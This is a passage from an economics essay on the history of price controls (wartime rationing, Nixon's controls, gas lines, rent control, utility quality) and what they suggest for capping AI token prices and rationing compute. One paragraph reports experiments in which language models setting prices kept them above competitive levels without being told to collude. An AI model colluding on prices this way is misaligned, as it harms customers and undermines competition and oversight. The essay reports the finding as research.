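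Needs differ, so equal rations rarely suit everyone. In the United States, local boards could grant extra coupons to people in particular need, which allowed favouritism. A government can also let people sell the coupons they don't use. This benefits both buyer and seller, but it doesn't increase the amount of bread baked.

Britain's controls produced less evasion than America's. Mills and Rockoff (1987) concluded in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* that this was because Britain regimented its economy more. The British government controlled every stage of production and limited the range of products at each stage. It also spent relatively more on managing and enforcing the rules, although the OPA had about 60,000 enforcers at its peak, according to City Journal's *Confessions of a Price Controller Revisited*.

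Mills and Rockoff also tested whether enforcement affected prices, using data for both countries from 1915 to 1960. Prices were lower in years with more enforcement cases relative to the size of the economy, after allowing for money, interest rates and output. They said only that this was consistent with their argument. They tried to estimate true wartime prices from indirect signs, such as raw material use and the amount of cash people held, but none of the estimates was plausible.

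This uncertainty matters for judging the whole programme. Paul Evans estimated in 1982 that controls held the American price level more than 30% below what it would otherwise have been, so a basket that sold for $70 would have cost at least $100 without controls. But Mills and Rockoff point out that Evans did not separate reported prices from the prices people paid. If black markets, bribes and smaller portions added 10% to what people paid, the basket cost $77, and controls had cut its price by 23%.

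The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites an estimate that, under wartime controls, falling quality alone hid a 5% rise in prices. It also dropped new cars, refrigerators and radios from its index because shops had none to sell. Independent Institute's *A Bogus Example of Controlling Inflation with Price Controls* argues that the controls failed to stem the rise in prices, but LPE Project's *Full Employment without Inflation* puts inflation at only 3.3% a year from 1942 to January 1946 and calls the programme an ultimate success.

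Mills and Rockoff's equations also show that controls held prices down considerably, so the Independent Institute's view is probably too strong. But the official figures overstate the programme's success by an amount that nobody has measured well.

### The price jump of 1946

After Japan surrendered in August 1945, President Truman directed the orderly removal of wartime controls and ended direct limits on wages, but kept the price ceilings. Rising wages then put pressure on the ceilings. In a later order, *Providing for the Continued Stabilization of the National Economy* (Truman Library), he told the Office of Price Administration (OPA) to raise ceilings for industries where approved wage increases had caused hardship.

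In April 1946 more than fifty economists wrote to the New York Times to ask Congress to keep price controls for another year. They included free-market thinkers such as Frank Knight, who feared an inflationary spiral if controls ended suddenly. In June Congress passed an extension with so many exceptions that Truman vetoed it, hoping for a stronger bill. Congress never passed one, and most price ceilings lapsed at the end of the month.

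Consumer prices rose 5.9% in July, and food prices rose 13.8%. Rents, which were still controlled, rose 8.7% between February 1946 and August 1948, while food prices rose 55.2%. Workers' real incomes fell 8% in the year to the first half of 1947. Labour's share of private income fell from 61.5% to 58.8%, and the share going to corporate profits rose from 11.6% to 14.0%.

Part of the jump was the official index catching up with what people already paid. Suppose half of a town's meat sold legally at 40 cents a pound in June 1946 and half sold on the black market at 60. If decontrol brought every pound to 50 cents, the official price would rise by 25%, though the average customer would pay the same as before. Poor harvests and pent-up demand also pushed prices up well into 1947, long after the ceilings had ended. But the ceilings had also postponed some of the inflation caused by wartime savings,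 which had built up while people had little to buy.

### Korea

When war broke out in Korea in 1950, American consumers remembered the shortages of the 1940s and rushed to buy. Food prices rose by nearly 10% in the last eight months of the year. Congress passed the Defense Production Act that September. After voluntary restraint failed, the new Office of Price Stabilization froze prices in early 1951, mainly for food and durable goods. Consumer prices then rose by only about 3% in the remaining eleven months of 1951.

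By 1953 the controls had gone, and prices rose by less than 1% that year. One explanation is that the controls had calmed panic buying, rather than holding down prices that excess money would otherwise have pushed up. The Federal Reserve had also been free to raise interest rates since March 1951, after years of holding down the government's borrowing costs. The panic buying might have ended without controls, so low inflation in 1953 is weaker evidence for them than it seems.

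### Nixon's controls

The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 gave the president power over prices and wages. Nixon used it on 15 August 1971 to impose a 90-day freeze on all wages, rents and prices, except for raw farm products, taxes and mortgage interest. The freeze began a programme of controls that *Controls and Inflation* (Kosters and Ahalt, 1977) calls the first of its kind in peacetime in the United States.

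After the freeze, officials let firms raise prices to cover higher costs, and the form of the rule affected profits. Suppose a lamp costs $8 to make and sells for $10, and the cost rises by 10%, to $8.80. A rule that allows the same percentage increase lets the price rise to $11, and the profit grows from $2 to $2.20. A rule that passes on costs dollar for dollar allows $10.80, and the profit stays at $2, a smaller share of the price. Nixon's officials used the percentage rule from November 1971, subject to limits on profit margins. They later loosened the controls, prices surged, and they froze prices again for two months. In August 1973 they switched to the dollar rule.

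Blinder and Newton (1981), in *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level*, made the most careful attempt to measure the controls' effect on prices. They estimated the share of consumer prices under control in each month, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated controls as either on or off. That share was 91% in the first freeze, 48% in early 1973 and 12% at the end. They left food and energy out of their price index because the oil crisis and bad harvests had raised those prices regardless of the controls.

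By February 1974, controls had lowered prices other than food and energy by 3.1% in one version of Blinder and Newton's model and 4.2% in the other. Sellers then caught up, and inflation excluding food and energy jumped from an annual rate of 5.9% to 12.7% between February and October 1974. By October, the price level was almost exactly what it would have been without controls in the first version, and more than 2% lower in the second. Controls also more than doubled the variability of inflation in the first version and nearly doubled it in the second. Blinder and Newton thought this added variability might be the most serious charge against controls.

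The estimates rest on only 32 months of controls and on the assumption that every industry was equally far below its natural price when its controls ended. Blinder and Newton also cite an earlier study that found controls eventually raised the price level by about 3.5%, but they doubted its method.

### When could general controls help?

Rockoff's central conclusion in *Drastic Measures* (1984), a history of American price controls since colonial times, is that controls can sometimes do more good than harm. Temporary controls may reduce the unemployment that usually comes with bringing inflation down. Suppose total spending and prices both grow by 8% a year, and the central bank cuts the growth of spending to 4%. Firms and unions still raise prices and wages by 8%, out of habit or because of existing contracts, so firms sell about 4% less and lay people off. A legal limit of 4% on price and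 wage increases would prevent this.

The best case for peacetime price controls depends on the central bank actually cutting the growth of spending. Under Nixon, monetary policy stayed expansionary and perhaps became more so. In his later Econlib overview, Rockoff calls even this best case weak. The public may mistake controls for a cure for inflation, which relieves the central bank of pressure to act.

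The argument has little direct use for AI while token prices are falling. It would matter if chips became so scarce that prices across an AI-run economy began to rise together.

### Are a few large sellers easier to control?

Galbraith drew on his years at the OPA for *A Theory of Price Control* (1952), where he argued that the prices of large industrial firms with few rivals are relatively easy to control. Such firms already set their own prices and keep them steady, and they employ administrators who can apply the government's rules. For example, U.S. Steel controlled two-thirds of American steelmaking capacity when it was founded in 1901 and set the market price of steel for six decades, according to Phenomenal World's *Controlled Prices* (2022). Officials who wanted to hold the price of steel could therefore deal mainly with one company. Galbraith later proposed that the government monitor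 prices and wages in peacetime at a few hundred big companies and the unions they bargained with (Laguerodie and Vergara, *The Theory of Price Controls*, 2008).

The record supports him on compliance. Sellers kept to the early ceilings on selected commodities before there were any penalties. Price control went much worse in clothing, where many small firms competed. Milner, in *Apparel Price Control during World War II*, finds that rising costs under the 1942 freeze made it hard for makers of cheap dresses and coats to carry on, so shops filled with more expensive styles. The OPA repeatedly tried and failed to keep the cheap lines in production. Mills and Rockoff's comparison also supports him, since Britain got better compliance with fewer products to police.

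Galbraith's case is weaker if he hoped that controlling the big firms would hold down prices in general. The OPA tried that in 1941 and early 1942, and prices rose by nearly 12% in a year. Rockoff explains that when buyers have more money than they can spend on controlled goods, they spend the rest on uncontrolled ones, whose prices rise faster. Producers then move labour and materials into making the uncontrolled goods, and the controlled ones become scarcer. Rockoff also thinks Galbraith exaggerated the big firms' market power, since most of them faced strong competition.

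The same thing could happen with AI chips. Suppose a GPU produces 4 million tokens an hour, and a price ceiling limits the largest AI companies to 60 cents per million tokens while small firms that run open-weight models may charge 90 cents. The large companies can pay at most $2.40 an hour for the GPU, and the small firms can pay up to $3.60. The chips will go to the small firms, and the government will have to extend the ceiling to those firms or ration the chips.

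### Caps on a few key prices

More recently, governments have tried to limit only a few important prices. Weber has made the best-known case for this. She and her colleagues used data on what American industries buy from one another to find the prices whose increases spread furthest, such as those of energy and basic materials. Suppose electricity is 10% of a baker's costs and flour is 40%, and electricity is also 25% of the miller's costs. If the price of electricity rises by 50%, the baker's costs rise by 5% directly. The price of flour rises by 12.5%, which adds another 5%. A limit on the price of electricity would prevent both increases.

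If AI did most production, tokens and compute would belong on such a list. In 1941, the economist Alvin Hansen suggested letting the price of a bottleneck good rise where this could quickly add capacity, and using controls and rationing only where it couldn't. In the short run, chip manufacturing seems closer to the case for controls and rationing.

The results of targeted caps depend heavily on who pays for them. In 2023 Germany limited the price of household gas to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on 80% of each household's expected use, and taxpayers covered the difference. Weber sat on the commission that proposed this. At a market price of 20 cents, a household expected to use 10,000 kilowatt-hours got €640 in relief however much it used. Using 1,000 kilowatt-hours less still cut its bill by the full €200. Suppliers received the market price, so the cap gave them no reason to sell less. A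 similar cap for AI could cover a fixed allotment of tokens and leave the rest at the market price.

Hungary capped petrol and diesel prices at 480 forints a litre in November 2021 and made fuel companies bear most of the cost. It lifted the cap in December 2022, after filling stations ran short. It also capped the prices of several basic foods, including flour, sugar and milk, from February 2022 until mid-2023. Inflation still passed 25% in January 2023, the highest in the European Union, although energy costs and a weak currency account for much of that.

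Argentina's supermarket price controls had better compliance but still achieved little. In a 2021 study, Diego Aparicio and Alberto Cavallo compared daily online prices of controlled and uncontrolled products from 2007 to 2015. The controlled products stayed on sale, but the effect on inflation was small and reversed as soon as the controls ended. Manufacturers introduced new varieties at higher prices, much as an AI company could launch a new model outside the cap.

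### What AI production would share with the wartime economy

AI has a few large sellers, and Galbraith thought prices were easy to control in such markets. These sellers also publish their prices and meter every token, so an inspector could check whether OpenAI or Anthropic obeyed a price ceiling more easily than whether thousands of dress manufacturers did. The parallel with wartime America is weaker on capacity. American factories could expand output quickly in 1942 because many had stood idle during the Depression, while in 2026 rising chip rental prices suggested that AI companies had little capacity to spare.

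AI production would also lack a shared aim like winning a war. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) credits the Allies' success to price controls combined with rationing and restraint in the wider economy, and contrasts it with Latin America, where controls were ineffective. Households in the 1940s accepted coupons, higher taxes and very high saving because they wanted to win. An AI company's customers would have no comparable reason to use less or to report a seller who overcharged. Some might accept limits for the sake of fairness, particularly if AI had taken their jobs, but nobody has tested to what extent.

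Price controls on goods made mostly by AI would also have no obvious end. Firms and workers in the Second World War didn't know when the fighting would stop, but they expected controls to end with it. A company can accept a thin margin for two or three years to keep its customers. If it expects the price ceiling to last as long as AI does most of the work, it has to decide whether the next data centre is worth building at that price.

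## When did price ceilings cause shortages, and would they for AI?

A price ceiling can raise output, cause a shortage or end production, depending on the seller's costs and capacity. Suppose one company makes a good at a marginal cost of $2 a unit, each customer wants one unit, and demand is

P = 10 − Q

where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units that customers will buy at that price. The company does best by charging $6 and selling 4 units, for a profit of $16. To sell a fifth unit, it would have to cut the price of all five to $5, and its profit would fall to $15.

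Under a ceiling of $4, customers want 6 units. The company makes $2 on each, so it supplies all 6, and sales rise by half with no shortage. Under a ceiling of $1, it would lose $1 on every unit, so it stops producing.

Now suppose the company can make only 5 units. A ceiling of $4 still raises sales from 4 units to 5, but it leaves one unit of demand unmet. The benefit then depends on who gets the 5 units.

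| | Customers' gain | Company's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, 4 units at $6 | $8 | $16 | $24 |
| Ceiling of $4, units go to those who value them most | $17.50 | $10 | $27.50 |
| Ceiling of $4, units go by lottery | $15 | $10 | $25 |
| Ceiling of $4, units go by queue | $12.50 | $10 | $22.50 |

In the lottery, someone who would have paid $9 may lose to someone who would have paid $4.50. In the queue, the wait grows until it costs each person $1, at which point only five people still want a unit. Customers do better than they did at $6, but the waiting uses up more than the ceiling gained, so the total is lower than with no ceiling.

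### Natural gas

From 1954 to 1989 the federal government limited the price of natural gas at the well. By the early 1970s customers wanted more gas at the legal prices than producers would sell, and the agency that set the ceilings had a long backlog of price cases. Until 1978 the ceilings covered only gas that crossed state lines, so producers sold more of their gas in the states where they produced it, and northern states ran short. Gas utilities there kept supplying the homes they already served but turned away many new ones. In the cold winter of 1976–77, schools and factories closed for lack of gas.

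The refusals caused the kind of loss shown in the table's lottery row. Davis and Kilian (2011), in *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings in the US Residential Market*, modeled how households choose a heating system and then how much fuel to use. They estimated that gas going to the wrong homes cost an average of $3.6 billion a year, which nearly tripled earlier estimates of the net loss to American consumers.

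The damage outlasted the ceilings because a house built with an oil furnace tends to keep it. *The Environmental Consequences of Price Regulation* (Hill, 2025) estimates that the extra heating oil caused an average of $9.13 billion a year in emissions damage through 2019, three decades after the ceilings ended. The damage was highest in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic. Both studies compare what households did with what a model predicts they would have done without the ceilings, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effect.

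Davis and Kilian's result depends on the lack of a resale market. A family with cheap gas could not sell it to a family without any, but a company with cheap tokens can use them to build a product and sell it to anyone. A token ceiling would therefore probably send less of the supply to the wrong users than the gas ceiling did, unless sellers banned resale. Businesses also moved their AI spending between providers quickly in 2026, which suggests few would be stuck with a second choice for decades.

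### Gasoline lines

American drivers queued for gasoline in 1973–74 and again in 1979. President Nixon's 1971 price controls covered oil products, and the world price of oil then rose. Manville (2020) explains in *Roads, Prices, and Shortages* that companies that imported oil at the world price lost money selling gasoline at the controlled price. More than 1,500 stations had closed at least temporarily by June 1973, four months before Arab producers began their embargo.

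The embargo probably disrupted 10 to 17% of the gasoline supply. A 10% cut would only have taken Americans back to what they used in 1970, but the share of drivers who reported trouble finding gasoline rose from 17% in November 1973 to 56% in January 1974. The controls were one cause, but Nixon had also ordered refiners to make 15% less gasoline so that homes would have heating oil. In 1979 the revolution in Iran reduced American oil supplies by only about 4%, but gas lines returned.

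A small shortfall can produce long lines because drivers don't cut back much when gasoline costs more. Suppose purchases fall by 0.2% for every 1% rise in price. Eliminating a 4% shortfall would then take a price rise of about 20%. If the price can't rise, the lines grow until the time drivers spend waiting is worth about as much to them as the extra 20% they would have paid. Frech and Lee (1987), in *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets*, studied both crises and, as Manville reports, estimated that waiting added 12% to the cost of gasoline for city drivers in December 1973 and 50% by March 1974.

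The later controls set a different limit for each company, so neighbouring stations often charged different prices, according to RAND's *Market behavior under partial price controls*. Drivers could wait for the cheaper gasoline or pay more and leave at once. The economists Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie studied 170 of these drivers and found that they valued an hour of waiting at about 78% of an hour's gross wage, as Wolff (2014) reports in *Value of time*. On that estimate, a driver who earned $10 an hour lost time worth $3.90 in a half-hour line. If the cheaper station saved him 20 cents a gallon, waiting was worthwhile only if he bought more than 19.5 gallons.

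Drivers therefore had a reason to buy more at each visit. A later paper, Deacon and Sonstelie's *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (1989), counted the cost of this change along with the cost of waiting. Together they came to 116% of what the controls had transferred from sellers to buyers, or $1.16 for every dollar that drivers saved at the pump.

The estimate may be somewhat high. Wolff inferred the value of time from how much drivers slowed down when gasoline became more expensive, and got about half the wage. He thinks earlier estimates also included people's dislike of waiting in line. But that dislike is part of the harm lines do, so it arguably belongs in the total.

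Even so, in a 1979 poll that Manville cites, 45% supported a national coupon system, while 22% supported letting prices rise to discourage driving. Knittel (2013), in *The Political Economy of Gasoline Taxes*, argues that people understood the burden of waiting because they were in the lines themselves. He suggests that either economists overstate how much people mind waiting for gasoline, or people cared more about how higher prices would affect the poor. Higher prices are hardest on people with little money, while waiting in line takes the same amount of time whatever a person's income.

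Knittel also describes how ending the controls may have worsened the 1979 shortage. The government announced in advance that it would relax them, which gave refiners a reason to hold gasoline back until prices were no longer controlled. An AI company can't store tokens, but it could delay releasing a new model until a ceiling expired.

### Rental housing

A rent ceiling can reduce supply without a visible queue. San Francisco limits how much a landlord may raise a sitting tenant's rent. In 1994 the city's voters extended the limit to small apartment buildings built before 1980, but similar newer buildings stayed exempt. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, compared the two groups of buildings.

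Tenants in the newly covered buildings were nearly 20% more likely to stay at their address, and fewer of them left the city. Their landlords reduced the rental housing they supplied by 15%, selling to owner-occupiers and redeveloping buildings. Diamond and colleagues estimate that this reduction raised rents across the city by 5.1%.

The higher rents cost tenants $2.9 billion in present value, according to the economists' brief for the Cato Institute. Future residents bore 42% of that, about $1.2 billion. The people who lived in the city in 1994 seem to have benefited overall. This comparison of similar buildings under different rules is stronger evidence than the gas and gasoline estimates, which rely on assumptions about what people would have done without controls. But the citywide rent increase and the $2.9 billion also depend on a model of how people choose neighbourhoods.

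An AI company could withdraw its supply much faster than a landlord could. If its own coding product had no price limit and earned more per chip, it could switch chips to that product within minutes. It could also use them for research or to serve customers abroad. Oil companies had a similar incentive in 1973, when American oil sold for more overseas than at home.

### Can a ceiling become a target?

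The economist F. M. Scherer suggested in 1970 that a ceiling above the market price might raise prices by showing a few sellers where to settle without any agreement. Otherwise, such a ceiling should have no effect, since sellers already charge less. Suppose two AI companies each have costs of 50 cents per million tokens, and competition would push the price close to that. The government sets a ceiling of $1. If both charge $1 and each sells a billion batches of a million tokens a month, each makes $500 million a month. A company that cut its price to 90 cents could take the whole market and make $800 million a month, but only until its rival matched the cut and the profits vanished. By staying at $1, it would make $1 billion in two months. Without a ceiling, each company would have to guess what high price the other had in mind.

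Economists have tested price ceilings in laboratory markets. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to him and each seller what it costs, and so knows the competitive price exactly, which nobody does in a real industry. Buyers and sellers then call out offers and trade whenever two of them agree. Isaac and Plott (1981), in *Price Controls and the Behavior of Auction Markets*, ran twelve such experiments with various price controls. Smith and Williams ran others the same year, including one with a ceiling five points above the competitive price.

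*Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) summarises experiments in which prices did not settle at the ceilings. Once traders had enough practice, a ceiling above the competitive price made no difference. Until then, it pushed prices down, away from the ceiling, and moved some profit from sellers to buyers. When the experimenters removed a ceiling, prices briefly jumped above its old level.

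Gode and Sunder showed that a ceiling above the competitive price can lower prices even when traders use no strategy. They simulated traders who made random offers, avoided losses and remembered nothing. Without a ceiling, the average price was 46.5, the competitive price. With a ceiling of 47, it fell to 45.01 because the ceiling ruled out high offers but not low ones.

The experimental markets differ from the AI industry. Several small sellers competed openly for each sale, which makes it hard to keep prices up, and they couldn't expand, leave the market or change the product. The experiments are good evidence that a ceiling does little harm in a busy auction, but weak evidence about its effect when a few companies publish their prices and watch each other for years.

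In a 2003 study, Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango examined American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped the interest rate that banks could charge. Their statistical model separated banks that would have charged more without the cap from banks that could have charged less but matched the cap together. They found that the second pattern was common in the early 1980s but faded by the end of the decade, as banks began to compete nationally.

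Like the early credit card market, the AI market has few companies, and each can see a rival's price cut the day it happens. If AI systems set the prices, they may settle on high ones even without a ceiling. In experiments that Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer released in 2024, language models set prices for competing sellers and often kept them above the competitive level without being told to collude. The experiments did not test a legal ceiling.

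The steep fall in token prices in 2026 suggests that sellers were competing hard. But a ceiling set at the March peak might still have kept OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices high if it had given them a price to settle on. A regulator could reduce this risk by lowering the ceiling as the market price fell, but a lower ceiling would be more likely to cause a shortage if costs rose.

### When would a ceiling on tokens cause a shortage?

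A company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, but every copy needs chips to run on. While some chips are idle, a ceiling above running costs has the same effect as the $4 ceiling with no capacity limit. Once every chip is busy, a lower price only adds customers the company can't serve.

Under the same price ceiling, a company can have idle chips at night and a shortage at midday. Suppose it can serve 100 billion tokens an hour and the ceiling is 60 cents per million tokens. At that price, customers want 80 billion tokens an hour at night and 130 billion at midday. A fifth of the chips are idle at night, and 30 billion tokens of demand go unmet each hour at midday.

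If the ceiling applied to the average price instead, the company could charge 40 cents at night and 80 cents at midday. If some customers moved their work to the night, so that demand was 100 billion tokens in each hour, the average price would still be 60 cents, there would be no shortage, and the company would sell 11% more tokens. This works only if enough customers can wait, which is more likely for a company that translates old documents than for one that answers customers' calls.

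A shortage would also give the company a strong reason to improve its software, because doubling a chip's output would double what the chip earns under the ceiling, as long as unserved customers remained. Oil producers in the 1970s could not raise output so quickly. Knittel shows that American oil production fell from 1974 to 1977, when the controls were strictest, and that there were some signs of a rise when Congress let prices go up. He calls this evidence "hardly conclusive".

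Software can't make up for a lack of chips indefinitely, so a government might want to cap the price of AI without discouraging new data centres. Congress tried something similar for oil in November 1973. Knittel describes a ceiling of $5.25 a barrel on oil from existing wells, while oil from new wells could sell for up to about $11, close to the world price of roughly $12. Companies therefore still had some reason to drill. But a refinery with old oil paid nearly $7 a barrel less than one that depended on imports, so the government had to make the refineries with old oil pay the others. Manville reports that officials changed the rules for crude oil hundreds of times over eight years.

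A similar rule for AI might cap the price of tokens from data centres that opened before a certain date and leave tokens from newer ones uncapped. The cheap tokens would do the same work as the expensive ones, just as the barrels did, so everyone would want the cheap ones and somebody would have to decide who got them. The company would also be tempted to claim that its capped tokens came from newer data centres. Checking that would be harder than checking an oil well, because one company's chips in several places can serve the same customer.

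### How to share out scarce compute

AI companies already ration compute, although no government has capped their prices. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so additional tokens cost them nothing until they reach a limit. Usage under a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at OpenAI's API prices, according to *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026). That is 70 times the fee, although the tokens probably cost OpenAI much less than that to produce.

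In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to run OpenClaw, a popular tool for AI agents, because of the load it put on the company's systems. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, wrote that its subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that users of the tool then had to pay by the token. Anthropic dealt with its shortage partly by raising the price for its heaviest users, which a legal ceiling could have prevented.

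In Manville's account of 1973, the government asked the big oil companies to share gasoline evenly among stations, but many favoured their own stations over independent ones. By June about 400 stations had closed for good, most of them independent. A company that can't raise its price has to choose customers some other way, and it will often favour its own business. A price ceiling on AI tokens might therefore need an equal access rule, or the shortage could fall mainly on companies that compete with the seller's own products.

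The simplest way to ration tokens is to limit each customer's use. Suppose a company can supply 100 units of compute a day to 100 customers, of whom 70 want one unit and 30 want two. A limit of one unit each brings total use down to the 100 units available. Sellers already meter every token, so the limit costs almost nothing to enforce. But it treats a customer who would use a second unit to find a fault in a bridge the same as one who would use it to write jokes. Heavy users can also get around the limit by opening extra accounts.

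Basing each customer's limit on past use avoids some of this but shuts out newcomers. The 1973 plan promised each gas station the share of supply it had received between September 1971 and August 1972. In an industry growing as fast as AI, a firm that started this year would get nothing because it would have no past use.

Queues would probably waste less for AI than they did for gasoline. A driver has to sit in the line, while a computer program can wait overnight with almost no loss to anyone, so Deacon and Sonstelie's 116% is a poor guide to work that can wait. For urgent work, the delay itself may be the main harm, and a hospital can't always wait behind a million routine jobs. The company could put urgent requests first, but then every customer would have a reason to call his requests urgent, and a computer can send a thousand copies of a request to improve its chances. Charging for a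 faster place in the queue would stop that, but the charge is effectively a price increase, and a regulator would have to decide whether the ceiling covers it.

Letting customers sell ration coupons to one another would let them decide who needs the compute more. Wartime governments generally did not allow such sales. Presidents Nixon and Carter both had gasoline coupons printed but never used them. Nixon's plan would have allowed each licensed driver 35 gallons a month.

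Ration coupons for AI would need a more carefully chosen unit than the gallon. Suppose a company's strongest model takes five times as much chip time per token as its ordinary one. If the coupons are for tokens, holders will use them on the strongest model, and a supply of chips that could have covered every coupon on the ordinary model will cover only a fifth of them. The coupons would have to be for chip time, and the government would need to know how much chip time each model uses. It would also have to decide who gets the coupons. Licensed drivers are easy to count, but most tokens go to companies, and an equal allotment for each company would give a bakery as much as a bank.

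## What happened to quality when the price was fixed?

A seller who can't change his price can still change the quality of what he sells. Whether he raises or lowers it depends mostly on how much he earns from each extra sale and how many customers he would gain or lose by changing it.

Suppose a baker sells 100 loaves a day at a fixed price of $3. A loaf costs him $2 to make with cheap flour and $2.40 with good flour. His customers would value the better loaf at 60 cents more. If he is the only baker in town, good flour might bring him 20 more sales a day. He would then earn 60 cents on each of 120 loaves, or $72, instead of the $100 he earns now, so he keeps the cheap flour. If he has rivals, good flour might bring him 100 of their customers, and he would earn $120. But if the council lowers the price to $2.50, he earns $50 with cheap flour and only $20 with good flour, even after doubling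 his sales.

The economist Michael Spence proved in 1975 that a monopoly selling at a fixed price improves its product only while the profit from new customers covers the cost. It ignores the benefit to people who would have bought anyway, so it improves the product too little. Spence put this result in a footnote, and others later used it to justify regulating quality as well as price, according to *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* (Beil, Kaserman and Ford, 1995).

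Regulating quality is hard because the regulator needs to know what an improvement is worth to the average customer, and prices show only what it is worth to customers who are close to leaving. If faster answers are worth $5 to a hospital and 10 cents to a student who might cancel, the company learns only about the 10 cents. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation might have an advantage because it rewards companies for using too much capital, and spare capacity and sturdier equipment often improve service.

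### Wartime goods

American manufacturers and shopkeepers found many ways to give less for the legal price during the Second World War. Hugh Rockoff's examples include butchers who added fat to hamburger, confectioners who shrank candy bars and used poorer ingredients, and landlords who cut back on maintenance.

Unions wanted the official price index to count this decline, because the government used the index to judge how far wages could rise. In January 1944 the union leaders George Meany and R. J. Thomas claimed that living costs had risen 43.5% since January 1941, while the index showed 23.4%. A committee of economists under Wesley Mitchell reviewed the dispute and concluded that the index understated the rise by 3 to 5 percentage points because of falling quality and other hidden increases. On that estimate, prices had risen by 26 to 28%, and the index had measured more than four-fifths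 of the rise.

The committee's range was largely an informed judgement, since nobody had tested most goods before and after the controls. But it suggests that the decline in quality offset only a small part of what the controls achieved. Buyers could also see much of that decline, as when a candy bar shrank, whereas a weaker AI model is often hard to notice.

### Telephone repairs and power cuts

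A price cap lets a company keep whatever it saves between reviews, even if some of the savings come from lowering quality. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) compared American telephone service under different kinds of regulation from 1991 to 2002. Under price caps and profit sharing, companies installed new lines faster, and customers reported fewer faults and were more satisfied. But the companies missed more installation appointments and took longer to fix reported problems. New equipment may explain the improvements, but keeping appointments and making repairs still requires staff.

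An earlier review, *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003), also found mixed results. But *Service quality and the impact of incentive regulation in telecommunications* (2004) found that the overall quality of the connections local companies sold to long-distance companies fell between 1991 and 2000. A decline over time can have other causes, such as the rapid growth of the network, so this is weaker evidence against caps than a comparison between states would be.

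The evidence on electricity is clearer. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka studied American power distributors from 1993 to 1999, as some states replaced rate-of-return regulation with price caps and similar plans. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) reports their main result, that quality fell under the new plans where regulators set no quality standards and improved where regulators added standards with rewards or penalties.

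Weiss and colleagues followed 143 electricity distributors in nine Latin American and Caribbean countries from 2003 to 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average customer's yearly time without power fell by 40% and the number of cuts per customer fell by 45%. Some of that improvement would probably have come anyway, but the incentives still had a significant effect in statistical models that tried to isolate it.

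Weak incentives do less to improve quality. One study that Weiss and colleagues cite found that British penalties for power cuts were too small to bring service up to an efficient level.

### Housing and water pipes

A landlord who has a queue of tenants at the legal rent can let a flat decay without losing income. *Rent Control* (Kholodilin, 2024) found 20 studies of how rent control affects housing quality. Fifteen found that it lowered quality, five found no effect and none found an improvement. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and the review was published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that favours free markets. But the count is so lopsided that neither problem is likely to reverse it.

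Tenants can still be better off. If rent control saves a tenant $200 a month and the landlord stops doing repairs that the tenant valued at $50 a month, the tenant gains $150. Kholodilin also found that 56 of 65 studies reported lower rents in controlled housing.

Decay is harder to see in water pipes. England privatised its water companies in 1989, and their regulator, Ofwat, reviews their prices every five years. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report*, published in July 2025 after a government-commissioned review led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, describes how the price formula could reward companies for neglecting maintenance. Since 2014 Ofwat had let companies move money freely between maintenance and other spending. A company that spent less than its maintenance allowance could count the difference as an efficiency saving, then use it elsewhere or pay it out as dividends.

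Ofwat also based allowances partly on past spending. Suppose a company needs £100 million for maintenance and spends £80 million. It books £20 million as a saving, and Ofwat may then set the next allowance closer to £80 million, so maintenance falls further behind. Companies had little reason to object, because Ofwat rewarded business plans that matched its own view of costs. This account comes from the Independent Water Commission, which relied mostly on evidence from companies, investors and regulators, who all had an interest in the outcome. The Commission did not measure how much neglect the formula caused.

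Ofwat tried to pay for quality by surveying customers and rewarding or fining companies according to their scores, but customer service did not improve. Drinking water did much better. Legislation sets detailed standards for it, which a separate inspectorate enforces and companies consistently meet. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) also finds that drinking water works relatively well, while pollution incidents, sewer overflows and supply interruptions remain serious problems.

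The government accepted five of the Commission's recommendations on the day they appeared, including replacing Ofwat with a single regulator, according to CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* (2025). A white paper in January 2026 accepted many more. But the bill to carry them out had not reached Parliament by 2 December 2026, when the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, called for the environment secretary to resign if it did not arrive by the end of the year (*DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*).

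### When the fixed price was too high

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares on flights between American states and kept new airlines off the main routes. An airline that wanted more passengers could not offer a lower fare, so it offered more flights, better meals and more room. In the early 1970s some jets had lounges, and American Airlines put electric pianos in its lounges.

Suppose 240 people fly a route each day, and each flight costs $6,000 to run. At a fare of $100, an airline needs 60 passengers to cover that, so the route can support four flights a day. If the Board raises the fare to $150, 40 passengers are enough. Each airline adds flights to attract the others' customers until there are six a day and the extra profit is gone. Passengers pay $50 more and wait less for the next plane.

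George Douglas and James Miller worked out this process in a 1974 study and concluded that many passengers were getting more frequent flights than they would have chosen to pay for, especially on long routes, where fares were furthest above cost. The Board did not set fares for flights within a single state. In 1975 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while a flight of the same length from Chicago to Minneapolis cost about $39. California's heavy traffic and good weather explain part of the difference.

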